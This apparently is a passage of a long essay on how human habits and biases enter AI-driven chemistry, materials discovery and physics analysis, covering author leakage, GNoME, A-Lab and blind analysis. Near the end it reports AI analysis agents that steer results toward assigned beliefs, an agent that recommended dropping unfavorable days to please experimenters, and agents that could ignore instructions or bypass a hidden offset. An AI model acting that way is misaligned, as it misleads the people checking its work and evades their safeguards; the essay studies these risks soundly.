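If chemists have habits, a program might be able to identify who made a molecule from its structure. Blevins and Quigley (2025) tested this in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioners. They used ChEMBL, a public database of experiments on drug-like molecules. Given only a molecule's structure, their program named a correct author within five guesses 60 percent of the time, choosing among 1,815 prolific authors. Guesses based only on how often each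 author appeared were right 0.15 percent of the time.

They then trained another program to predict whether a molecule would act on a given protein, using the protein's name and the list of likely authors but not the molecule's structure. It scored 0.652 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every active molecule ranks above every inactive one. A program that received the structure instead of the author list scored 0.656. Blevins and Quigley interpret this to mean that a program can do well on such data by learning which laboratories work on which proteins. If one laboratory has spent ten years on molecules that block a certain enzyme, a new molecule in its style probably blocks that enzyme too.

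However, the list of likely authors contains a lot of chemical information. The first program computed the list from the molecule's structure, and Blevins and Quigley could recover many structural features from it with simple probes. Molecules that resemble the work of the same laboratory also resemble each other, and similar molecules often act on the same proteins for purely chemical reasons. The two scores therefore show only that habit could explain the predictions. Blevins and Quigley recommend testing programs on authors absent from the training data, which would be more informative.

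Jablonka (2026), in *Clever Materials*, ran similar tests on five kinds of materials data, using predicted authors, journals and publication years. For battery capacity, predictions based on these were no better than always guessing the average. For solar cells made of perovskites (a family of crystals), they identified the most efficient tenth with an accuracy of 0.900, against 0.899 for a model that used the chemical composition. These similar scores are weak evidence that the two methods work equally well, because about nine in ten cells are outside the top tenth, and a program that put every cell in that group would also score about 0.9. Jablonka acknowledges that the size of the effect depends on how it is measured. How much a model can gain from chemists' habits evidently varies a great deal between datasets.

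### Predicting discoveries and discoverers

In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) deliberately added information about people to their data, whereas in all the studies above it got in by accident. They wanted to predict the materials that scientists would soon link to a useful property, such as thermoelectricity, the ability to turn a difference in temperature into electricity.

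Their program treats each paper as a set that contains its authors and the materials and properties in its title or abstract. It then takes random walks through the papers of the previous five years:

1. Start with the property, and pick a random paper that mentions it.
2. Pick a random author or material from that paper.
3. Pick another paper that contains the same author or material, and repeat for up to 20 steps.

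A walk might go from thermoelectricity to a researcher who has studied it, then to a compound they worked on for another purpose. If many walks connect a compound to the property, researchers interested in the property are likely to come across the compound.

A number called alpha (α) controls how often the walk picks materials instead of authors. The probability of picking a material is α/(α + 1). If a paper has nine authors and mentions one material, an even draw would pick the material one time in ten. With α = 1 the walk picks it half the time, and with α = 3 three-quarters of the time. As α approaches infinity, the probability of picking an author approaches zero.

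After 250,000 walks, the program deletes the authors and treats each walk as a sentence of materials and properties. It learns which ones tend to occur close together, as language software does with words. Its predictions are the 50 materials closest to the property. Sourati and Evans compared it with an earlier program that learned the same way from the text of abstracts.

With α = 1, the program's predictions for energy materials came true about twice as often between 2001 and 2018 as the text program's. For new uses of existing drugs, the share of predictions that came true was 43 percent higher. For COVID-19, 36 to 38 percent of the program's candidates, depending on the version, had entered clinical trials after a year, compared with 10 percent of the text program's.

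Not all of this came from information about authors. The version without that information also beat the text program on energy materials, perhaps because the many vague words in abstracts make the text program less accurate. Sourati and Evans ran a better removal test in an extra experiment, using a different kind of network with and without authors. Precision for the three energy properties was 62, 58 and 74 percent with authors and 48, 50 and 58 percent without them, so information about people added 8 to 16 percentage points.

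But that was its value for predicting what people would publish. For energy materials, a discovery meant the first paper to mention a material together with the property. For COVID-19, it meant that someone had registered a trial, whatever the trial found. The program's choice of progesterone, for example, counted as correct because two teams decided to test the hormone after noticing that fewer women than men were dying. It would still have counted if progesterone had made patients worse. Other correct picks that the text program missed were oxygen, calcium, zinc and vitamin D, all of which doctors already knew well.

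A made-up example shows how such a score can mislead. Compound A has a 30 percent chance of being a good thermoelectric, and if it is, there is an 80 percent chance that someone will report it within ten years. Compound B has a 60 percent chance of being good, but only a 10 percent chance of being reported if it is, because nobody who studies thermoelectrics has heard of it. The chance of a reported success is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent for A and 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 percent for B. A program built to predict publications should choose A, although B is twice as likely to be a good material. Knowing where researchers are looking helps estimate whether a good compound will be reported, but not whether a compound is good.

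Sourati and Evans also predicted who would make the discoveries, by following walks from a property through a material to an author. Of the 50 authors they ranked highest, on average 40 percent published a discovery about thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials in the following year, and 20 percent did so for solar materials. Predicting a discoverer requires a human model, even if only a crude one built from lists of papers, because it means predicting what a person will do. A prediction of the discovery itself needs such a model only to the extent that its score depends on when people make the discovery.

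### Avoiding the crowd

Sourati and Evans then turned the program around, to look for promising materials that researchers were unlikely to think of. It gives each material two numbers. Distance measures how many steps separate the material from the property in the network of papers and authors, and plausibility measures how closely the text of past papers connects them. After putting both on a common scale, the program combines them with a weight called beta (β), which runs from −1 to 1:

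score = β × distance + (1 − |β|) × plausibility.

Suppose material A is close to the crowd, with a distance of −1 and a plausibility of 1, and material B is far from it, with a distance of 1 and a plausibility of 0.8. With β = 0, only plausibility counts, so A ranks first with a score of 1 to B's 0.8. With β = 0.2, A scores −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 and B scores 0.2 + 0.64 = 0.84, so B ranks first. A negative β favors materials near the crowd.

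Sourati and Evans couldn't use publications to test predictions that nobody was likely to pursue, so they used scores that don't depend on whether anyone has studied the material. For thermoelectrics they used a property calculated from quantum mechanics, and for diseases they used data on how proteins interact. As β rose above zero, the predictions moved further from what scientists were likely to study, and scientists went on to publish far fewer of them. The average merit scores, however, held up until β reached about 0.4. For thermoelectrics they rose markedly, and in the cases examined they exceeded the average for the discoveries that scientists published.

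The most consistently promising values of β were between 0.2 and 0.3. The calculation behind this range favors predictions that are both plausible and unlikely to occur to scientists, so some avoidance of scientists' likely ideas was bound to help. The rise in the merit scores is better evidence, though these scores are estimates, not experimental results. Chemists may have avoided a compound with excellent calculated properties because it is poisonous or falls apart in air.

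The program needs data on which topics researchers are likely to connect even when it is avoiding those topics, so it uses the same information about authors whether β is positive or negative. With a positive β, it searches for things that people are likely to overlook, which was one of the abilities that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. It can predict only that few researchers will connect two topics, which is much easier than predicting what an inspector will miss in a design. Still, the program models humans, which AlphaFold does not do.

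### Where the data already are

Programs given no information about researchers can still end up following them. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Nature accepted for publication. They used one language model to identify roughly 311,000 papers that used AI, and another to place every paper on a map where similar topics lie close together. Samples of the AI papers covered a range of topics 4.63 percent narrower than samples of other papers did. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that their authors were working in parallel rather than building on each other's results.

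The amount of available data explained where scientists used AI much better than funding or a topic's earlier popularity did. This could create a loop in which chemists produce data about what interests them, AI works best where there are plenty of data, and its results expand those same topics. Scientists also have a personal reason to use AI, because those who used it published about three times as many papers as those who did not.

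The narrowing is small, however, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. They compared AI papers with other papers, so their results don't show that science as a whole has become narrower. Most of their evidence comes from older kinds of machine learning, and their results for language models are preliminary.

To keep chemists' habits from shaping the records, Jia and colleagues propose that chemists list all the options, rule out those that are impossible, too dangerous or too expensive, and pick at random from the rest. A machine could do the picking without knowing what chemists usually prefer, although somebody has to decide how much danger and expense is too much. This is practical when an experiment takes a day and a few grams of material. But nobody would choose drugs for a clinical trial that way, so a program that learns from trials will have to learn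 from what people thought was worth testing.

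## Who decides what counts as a new or useful material?

Materials scientists usually ask whether a crystal is stable, new and useful before calling it a discovery. The octopus builders in Davidad's test would agree with people about stability, because it depends on atoms. But they would count different crystals as new, because they would already have made different compounds, and they might consider a material useful even if it contained arsenic.

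### Stability

A compound is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by regrouping into other compounds. Suppose A and B are elements, with their energies set at zero, and the only known compound is AB, at −400 meV per atom. (A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, a unit of energy used at the scale of atoms.) A new compound, A₃B, could break up into AB and two spare atoms of A. Half the atoms would then be in AB, so the average energy would be −200 meV per atom. If A₃B has a calculated energy of −150 meV per atom, it is 50 meV above that average and will tend to break up, but at −250 meV it is stable.

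On a graph of energy against composition, the convex hull is the boundary formed by the lowest energies that any combination of compounds can reach. Stable compounds lie on it, and a compound's height above it measures how unstable the compound is. The hull moves as researchers add compounds. For example, a compound A₂B at −280 meV would be stable if it competed only with A and AB, which together would average −267 meV. But once someone finds the stable compound A₃B, A₂B is 20 meV above the hull, because one A₃B and one AB average −300 meV.

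In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) used this test to search for crystals in bulk with GNoME, a Google DeepMind system. GNoME generated more than a billion candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, and also tried random arrangements of atoms. A neural network predicted which candidates were stable, and an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation checked the promising ones. The search ran for six rounds, and the results of each round became training data for the next. At first, fewer than 6 percent of the structures the network picked passed the check, but by the end more than 80 percent did.

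GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the compounds already in the databases. Only 381,000 of them were still stable when also compared with one another, and these ended up on the new hull. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) nevertheless credits GNoME with over 2.2 million new stable materials. GNoME also pushed at least 5,000 older compounds off the hull.

GNoME does not model humans. The known crystals it started from partly reflect what chemists chose to make, but the calculations used to judge its candidates depend only on atoms. People do choose how close to the hull a candidate must be to qualify. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026) reports that later releases widened GNoME's tolerance from 0.05 to 1 meV per atom, which brought the public list to 554,054 entries.

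The calculations can also be wrong. When Merchant and colleagues used a more accurate method, 84 percent of the new compounds with two or three elements remained stable. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, looked up 31 compounds in more than one large database and found that 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. These errors are about matter, so a compound can lose its place on the hull because someone finds a competitor or improves the calculation, but not because chemists' preferences change.

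### Elements that share positions

*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) looked for GNoME compounds that were credible, novel and useful, and found scant evidence of any that were all three. Its most common criticism was about how the atoms were arranged. The calculations treat a crystal at absolute zero and give each element its own positions. In a hot furnace, similar elements tend to share positions at random. GNoME's TbSmSeO₂, for instance, keeps terbium and samarium apart, although their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. If they mix, the crystal has the same structure as La₂SeO₂, which chemists described in 1960.

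Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten entries at random from DeepMind's list and matched all ten to known structures, usually by letting similar elements share the same positions. Ten is a small sample, but if only half the list had such matches, all ten would match about once in a thousand tries. Merchant and colleagues had counted more than 45,500 new structure types. The counts probably differ so much because software can classify an ordered arrangement of elements as new even when the atomic positions match a known structure.

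This objection is partly about matter, and a laboratory can determine whether terbium and samarium mix. If they do, chemists still have to decide whether a new combination of elements in an old structure is a new compound, which depends on a standard people set.

Independent experimenters have made 736 of the structures that GNoME predicted. DeepMind's researchers regard it as a success when people make a compound that GNoME predicted from data collected up to 2021, and even the critics of GNoME's sister project agree.

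### A-Lab's recipes

That project was A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab's robots mixed powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. Software then identified the compounds in the sample. A-Lab's targets were on the hull or within 10 meV of it, and its builders had removed compounds that appeared in several collections of known compounds.

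For each target, A-Lab proposed up to five recipes, based on 33,343 recipes that software had extracted from 24,304 publications. The first used the most common ingredients in that collection. For the others, a model represented each material as a list of numbers, so that materials with similar recipes had similar lists. A-Lab found the known material whose list was most like the target's, copied that material's ingredients and used another model to add any that were missing. A program trained on published heating data chose the temperature.

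If no recipe turned more than half of the sample into the target, a second algorithm proposed new ones, using calculated energies and results from A-Lab's own furnaces. Like Sun's odd strontium recipe, these were meant to leave plenty of energy for the last step. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, the algorithm replaced a route that left 8 meV per atom with one that left 77, and the yield rose by about 70 percent.

By the team's current count, the published recipes were enough for 30 of A-Lab's 36 successes. A-Lab therefore relied heavily on chemists' habits, but only to decide what to try. It did not predict what a chemist would think of the result, and 70 percent of its 353 recipes failed to produce their target, however popular the ingredients were.

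### New to whom?

The team originally reported making 41 of 58 targets in 17 days, under the title *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reexamined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials were new. They found problems with 35 of the 36 compounds that A-Lab had classed as full successes, including two that people had helped to finish. Some had more than one problem:

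| Problem | Compounds affected | What the disagreement is about |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray data very poorly | 18 | Matter |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one, usually with elements mixed | 8 | Whether a mixed version counts as the target |
| Nothing shows that the elements are ordered, and a mixed version is already known | 24 | Matter, and then what counts as new |
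| The compound is correct but someone has already reported it | 3 | What is in the literature |

One of the compounds was Mg₃NiO₄, which the team had obtained by regrinding and reheating A-Lab's sample. If magnesium and nickel had their own positions, as predicted, the X-ray pattern would have an extra peak, and it doesn't. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both form cubic crystals, with repeating units 4.214 and 4.172 ångströms wide. A random mixture of the two should have a width close to their weighted average:

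¾ × 4.214 + ¼ × 4.172 ≈ 4.203 ångströms.

The structure file supplied with the A-Lab paper gives 4.203. So the sample seems to have had the intended composition, but with the metals mixed at random, an arrangement chemists have studied for years. Five other products were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a lead pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

According to Leeman and colleagues, the A-Lab group conceded that the system fell short of human standards but maintained that it could quickly prove that a substance can be made. In 2026 the group published an *Author Correction*, explaining that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The group removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reclassified four others as inconclusive, which left 36 successes out of 57 targets. The title now refers to "inorganic materials". The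 corrected paper also states that a partly mixed version of a target counts as a success.

That definition accounts for much, but not all, of the gap between the group's 36 successes and the three that Leeman and colleagues accept. After reanalyzing the data by hand, the group maintains that each of the 36 patterns makes sense only if the target is present, whereas Leeman and colleagues had explained several of them with known compounds. Better measurements could settle those cases, but not whether "new" means new to A-Lab or new to everyone.

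A program could check whether a compound is new to everyone without modeling people if it had a complete list of reported compounds, but no such list exists. The database that A-Lab and others use to find targets labels some known compounds as theoretical, and many known compounds are missing from the standard collection of crystal structures.

### Generative design and newer laboratories

Even a good list of known materials may not help if the program fails to match a material to its entry. In January 2025 Microsoft presented MatterGen, which generates crystals with requested properties instead of picking them from a list of candidates. As a demonstration, the researchers used it to design TaCr₂O₆, made a version with the metals mixed, and reported a new compound. Juelsholt (2026) pointed out in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that chemists had reported an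 oxide with the same structure in 1971, and that this oxide was in MatterGen's training data. MatterGen's check had missed it, apparently because a program can describe the same crystal in several ways and treat each as different.

Juelsholt calls the two compounds identical, which goes a little too far. In the old compound, half the metal atoms are tantalum. The Microsoft team had aimed for a third, and Juelsholt's analysis of the team's data gives 43 percent. Chemists can mix the two metals in a continuous range of proportions, so a program could keep generating "new" compounds by changing the ratio slightly. Juelsholt would count a new ratio only if nobody had expected such a mixture to form or if it had especially good properties. These conditions refer to what people expect and want.

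Di Gianluca and colleagues used a stricter rule when they tried to make 34 compounds from the databases. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered crystal formed and nobody had already reported the compound, and three predictions passed. Eight compounds formed an ordered crystal, but the researchers later found three of these in the literature through a more thorough search. Ten others formed with elements mixed, and most of the rest separated into several compounds.

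The X-ray data were sometimes not enough to tell whether a material's atoms were ordered or mixed. In two aluminum alloys, iron and cobalt scatter X-rays so similarly that ordering them would add lines at most 0.04 percent as strong as the strongest line. The researchers classed both alloys as mixed, while acknowledging that either could be the predicted crystal. A program could follow the same convention, but only after somebody had chosen it.

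Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that AI needs deep chemical insight to turn predictions into real materials. But the insight missing in these cases is about atoms, so a machine could use it without modeling humans. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a program that estimates from a compound's formula alone whether its elements will mix. Of the 34 compounds, 11 had a low risk of mixing and passed two calculated tests of stability. Eight of those 11 formed ordered crystals, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers found this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new compounds.

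Neither rule helps with discoveries that nobody planned. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) describes an attempt to make Ba₂TbO₄. Someone cleaned the platinum crucible with acid and accidentally left it standing, and crystals of an unexpected platinum compound grew as the acid evaporated. Under A-Lab's criterion, this would have been a failure because the sample was not the target. A machine could at least flag any X-ray pattern that matches nothing on its list, and people could then decide whether to investigate.

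### Usefulness

The dispute over GNoME is partly about what the word "material" means. Cheetham and Seshadri write that a compound becomes a material only when it shows some use. By that standard, GNoME had produced no materials, only a list of proposed compounds. DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), used the word more freely, but on usefulness it said only that the stable crystals "could power future technologies".

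The list's radioactive compounds are a more serious problem. About 41,700 of its 384,870 entries, or 11 percent, contain at least one of six highly radioactive elements, including promethium and actinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Actinium's scarcity and rate of decay are physical facts, but they make a compound useless only because of what people would want to do with it.

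A-Lab's builders dealt with this by giving the program a list of elements to avoid. They ruled out several elements as radioactive, mercury and arsenic as toxic, and platinum, gold and others as exceedingly rare. A program can apply such a list without information about why people avoid mercury, but the list still reflects the judgment of the people who wrote it. They allowed lead, which is also toxic, and A-Lab used it to make relatives of Naples yellow. All three new compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made contain platinum, so A-Lab would not have tried them.

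Once people have named a purpose, much of the remaining work is calculation or measurement. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 GNoME compounds that might conduct lithium ions in solid batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri objected that those mentioned in the paper contain ingredients, such as tellurium and iodine, that let lithium move easily but usually break down at a battery's voltages. Their objection concerns how the materials behave, and a better calculation could take it into account. *Screening novel cathode materials from the Energy-GNoME database* (2025) applies calculations of this kind to another battery part. MatterGen's target, a high resistance to compression, was also measurable. Its compound reached 169 gigapascals, but the one from 1971 reaches 181, so by this measure the new recipe was worse than the old one.

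Cost is harder to calculate in advance. A-Lab's builders checked by hand whether ingredients were available and suggested that a program could do it from suppliers' websites. A program can also look up today's prices, which result from human behavior, but a successful material can change the price of its own ingredients. Suppose a new battery material stores 20 percent more energy than the old one and costs 10 percent more. It then stores about 9 percent more per dollar. If battery makers buy so much of it that its rarest element becomes scarce and the extra cost rises to 30 percent, it stores about 8 percent less per dollar than the old one. To foresee this, somebody has to predict how much battery makers will buy and whether mining companies will open new mines.

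## Does physics need a model of the physicist?

A star crosses the middle of a telescope's view at a definite moment, whatever anyone believes or wants. But until instruments could record that moment automatically, people had to, and careful observers disagreed about when it was.

### The personal equation

Astronomers in the eighteenth century timed a star by watching it drift past a thin wire in the telescope while listening to a clock tick the seconds. If the star was 4 units short of the wire at one tick and 6 units past it at the next, it had crossed four-tenths of a second after the first tick. In 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, dismissed an assistant named Kinnebrook, whose times were as much as a second later than Maskelyne's. Museums Victoria quotes the complaint that the assistant had a "vicious way of observing the times of the Transits too late".

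About two decades later, the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel compared times with another observer over several nights and found that his own were earlier by more than a second. So skilled observers could differ by as much as the gap Kinnebrook was fired for. Astronomers called each observer's habitual error a personal equation.

The error cancels when one person times two stars and subtracts one time from the other, but it matters when observers in two cities time the same star to work out how far apart the cities are. The Earth turns 15 arcseconds per second, so a one-second disagreement would misplace a city on the equator by about 460 meters.

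To correct for this, astronomers often tested observers. If one observer regularly recorded times 0.3 seconds later than another, they could subtract 0.3 seconds from that observer's times. That made the two consistent without showing which was right. Christie's *Description of the Personal Equation Machine of the Royal Observatory, Greenwich* presented a device for measuring each observer's absolute error, including how it varied with a star's brightness, speed and direction. For one telescope in Edinburgh, applying personal equations reduced the probable error of a night's time measurement from 32 to about 20 milliseconds.

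A personal equation is a human model, but a very narrow one, since it predicts only when someone will record a crossing. Astronomers needed it because a person was part of the instrument, and they needed it less as machines took over the observer's work. The Edinburgh telescope already had a micrometer. The observer turns a screw to keep the micrometer's wire on the moving star while the instrument records the time. A light sensor that records the crossing electronically needs no observer, and its delay is a physical property of the sensor.

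### Stopping at the expected answer

Physicists can also influence a result after the measurements are taken, when they estimate its uncertainty. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined historical measurements of the fundamental constants and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. They compared this with the overconfidence that psychologists find in people's judgments. Youden, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, had noticed that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times the stated error. Youden wrote that the stated errors had no more to do with the real ones than the laboratory's neatness did. *Not Normal* (2016) found that medical researchers generally judge their uncertainties about as well as physicists do.

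Stated errors can be too small just because an instrument has an unknown fault. Results that lean toward an expected value are more suspicious. Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 agreed with one another but were about 17 kilometers per second too low. Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* quotes a later review of these experiments, which suggested that an investigator looks for errors until the result is close to the accepted value and then stops.

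An invented example shows how this can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the true value of a constant is 100 and the accepted value is 97. A team's analysis contains two mistakes, one that adds 6 and one that subtracts 3, so the first result is 103. The team looks for a mistake, corrects the one that added 6, and gets 97. This matches the accepted value, so the team publishes it and never finds the second mistake. The published result is as far from the truth as the first one was, and the next team will have even more reason to expect 97.

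Klein and Roodman looked for this pattern in more than 80 measurements of four quantities from particle physics, such as the lifetime of the neutron. They used chi-squared, which divides the gap between each measurement and a reference value by the measurement's stated error, then adds up the squares of the results. If the stated errors are realistic, the total should be close to the number of measurements. The total was 131 against the average published before each measurement and 250 against the modern value, so typical gaps were about 1.3 and 1.7 times the expected size, respectively.

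The measurements were closer to what physicists believed at the time than to what turned out to be true. Klein and Roodman did not consider this proof of bias, because they had picked the four quantities themselves and because experimenters who use the same technique can share an undiscovered fault. Measurements can also agree with each other too well. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives the example of 14 results on B meson lifetimes that were so close together that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5 percent of the time.

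Bias can also enter when physicists choose which particle collisions to count. Klein and Roodman consider a search that begins with 2,500 background events and applies ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90 percent of the events that reach it. About 872 events (2,500 × 0.9¹⁰) should remain. If the physicists adjust each rule while watching the result, and each ends up keeping 1 percent more events than it should, about 963 will remain. Chance typically changes such a count by about 30 (√872), so the surplus of 91 looks like a three-sigma signal, which random variation would rarely produce. Klein and Roodman add that it takes some effort, or bad luck, to get a bias of even 1 percent in every rule.

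### Hiding the answer

In a blind analysis, physicists hide the result from themselves until they have finished choosing how to do the analysis, which prevents them from steering toward the result they expect. Frank Dunnington did this in the early 1930s when measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation required the angle between the electron source and the detector, so Dunnington asked a machinist to make it close to 340 degrees and did not measure it exactly until the rest of the work was done.

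Modern experiments usually hide the answer with software. The KTeV experiment measured a small number that describes one difference between the behavior of matter and antimatter. Two earlier experiments had disagreed about it, and theorists' estimates varied widely. KTeV's program therefore displayed

hidden result = s × true result + C,

where s was either 1 or −1 and C was a random offset. The method has five steps:

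1. A random-number generator picks s and C, and nobody looks at them.
2. The physicists analyze the data but see only the hidden result.
3. They correct mistakes, choose which data to keep and estimate the uncertainty.
4. They agree that the analysis is finished.
5. They reveal s and C and calculate the true result.

Suppose, in units of one ten-thousandth, that the true result of the current analysis is 20, s is −1 and C is −47. The screen shows −20 − 47 = −67. The physicists then find a mistake in how they simulated the detector, and correcting it raises the true result to 23. The screen now shows −70. They can see that the correction changed the result by 3, which they need to know to estimate the uncertainty, but they can't see whether it moved the result toward or away from an earlier measurement. After they finalize the analysis, they subtract −47 from −70 to get −23, then reverse the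 sign to get 23.

The KTeV physicists had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating their uncertainties, but they kept the offset hidden until a week before the announcement. They could still correct a mistake they found after removing the offset. The psychologist Robert MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that researchers may continue to analyze the data at that point but have to label the later work as less credible.

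Blinding can also hide things physicists ought to see. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who concentrated on removing background events in a search for a rare pion decay, because the limit from an earlier experiment suggested that the signal would be tiny. The signal was about a hundred times larger than that limit and "could have been seen on the first day". Blinding also doesn't correct a badly calibrated detector.

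### Does blind analysis need a human model?

MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) trace the idea to physicists, including Richard Feynman, who noticed that new estimates of constants were often suspiciously close to published ones. They quote Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". So the people who developed the procedure knew something about their own weaknesses, but others can follow it without that knowledge. The same is true of the significance threshold in Levi's reply to Rudner.

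Designing a new blind can take more knowledge of people. The BABAR experiment compared how B mesons and their antiparticles decay over time. Even with the final number hidden, a physicist could see the difference on a graph of the decay times, so the designers flipped one of the two curves and shifted the time axis by a hidden amount. They also ruled out drawing the fitted curve over the data, because its shape would have revealed the answer. To make these choices, they had to predict what a colleague would notice on a graph, which takes a simple human model.

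The basic reason for blinding has little to do with psychology, however. Roodman says that agreement with earlier results contains no real information about whether an analysis is internally correct. This is slightly too strong, because a wildly different answer often comes from a mistake. But anyone who looks for mistakes only when the answer is unexpected will tend to leave in the mistakes that make the answer look right. The octopus builders from Davidad's test would have the same problem, and so would a machine that kept correcting its code until the output matched a stored value.

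Whether a machine needs a blind therefore depends on what information it has and what makes it stop analyzing the data. A simple curve-fitting program gives the same answer no matter what earlier experimenters published. An AI agent based on a language model may have read the published value, and its user may have told it what result they hope to find.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a belief alone could bias such agents. They gave the agents the same data and question but assigned them opposing beliefs, for instance that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained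 after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to break any real link between immigration and welfare attitudes.

In the first round, the two groups got nearly the same results. The gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they chose what to report. Blinding would have hidden the information that guided both choices. Reviewing the reports afterward was a poor substitute, because another AI found no major error in 86 percent of them.

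*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) studied a similar question but found that telling agents to take an anti-immigration view changed their methods, not their average estimates or final verdicts. The bias evidently depends on how researchers set up the task. Both studies also used social or medical questions with many defensible analyses, so they provide little evidence about how large the effect would be in physics.

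Agents may also favor the results a user wants without being assigned any belief. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped people compare versions of a product. The experimenters wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent recommended dropping days with unfavorable results. Kumar and Garrabrant had worried about this kind of output, which appeals to the person who is supposed to check it.

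Physicists have begun to put similar safeguards around AI agents. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had agents plan and carry out whole analyses of archived collider data, with other agents as reviewers. People kept control of one step, the decision to reveal the hidden result. This safeguard matters most when the agents repeat a known measurement, such as one of the Higgs boson's decays, because they can look up the answer. It matters less for another of the agents' measurements, which was of a type nobody had made before with electron–positron collisions.

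*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a weaker protection, in which researchers told an agent not to use published values as targets. An agent can fail to follow that instruction. An agent with access to all the code can also run the analysis without the hidden offset, so the offset is safer on a computer the agent can't reach.

### Machines that look for laws

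Analysts of any kind usually start with quantities that people have already defined. According to *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), the vast majority of programs that look for equations in data rely on people to supply the relevant variables, such as position and velocity. In *AI-Newton* (2025), Fang, Jian and colleagues tried to have a program define most of these quantities itself.

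AI-Newton works on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes. It starts with times, positions and lengths, and combines them by arithmetic and differentiation. In each trial, it picks an experiment and a few quantities and looks for a combination that stays constant or equals zero. If it finds one, it may name the combination and use it in later trials. It defines a ball's velocity as the rate at which its position changes, and the ball's mass by how far it stretches a standard spring.

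When a law fails in a new experiment, AI-Newton tries adding a simple term. For example, it can discover that the total of mass times speed squared (mv²) stays the same when balls collide elastically, but that quantity changes for a ball on a spring. The table shows invented values for a ball of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness k = 4.

| Stretch of the spring (x) | Speed (v) | mv² | kx² | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
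| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 1.44 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Adding kx² makes the total constant again. This is conservation of energy, except that physicists put a factor of ½ in front of both terms. Fang and colleagues report that AI-Newton's laws differ from the textbook versions by a factor of 2, which doesn't change their predictions.

In runs of up to 1,200 trials, AI-Newton found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the law of gravitation. The order of discovery varied from run to run. AI-Newton could define mass by how far a hanging ball stretches a spring, which physicists call gravitational mass, or by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring, which they call inertial mass. It detected that the two always have the same value and kept only one.

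Fang and colleagues describe the system as having no prior physical knowledge, which is true only in a limited sense. They specified which objects were balls and which were springs, what the system could measure, and how the parts were connected. They also gave it the rule that a quantity that stays constant should be named, which is a large part of how physicists think. They generated the data by simulating Newton's laws and adding random errors. All of this made the problem much easier than the one Newton faced, though none of it is a model of a human.

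A rediscovery test can't be blind for the designers either. They know which laws the program should find, so they can keep improving it until it finds them, much as physicists measuring the speed of light may have kept correcting their experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) partly addresses this by placing AI agents in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, where they have to propose experiments and work out which features matter. The agents can't pass by reciting a textbook, though, as language models, they have learned from human writing in other ways.

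*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that was given even less, only videos of nine physical systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, one for each color at each point in the image. A neural network learned to predict the next frames by compressing the current ones into a much shorter list of numbers.

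The program then estimated how many variables the system needed by counting how many compressed frames lay within a certain distance of a given one. If the frames vary along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbors. On a surface, the number quadruples, and with four independent variables it grows sixteenfold. For a rigid double pendulum, the program correctly found four variables, which physicists would usually take to be two angles and the speeds at which they change. For a double pendulum with an elastic arm, it found six. A second network then compressed each list to exactly that many numbers.

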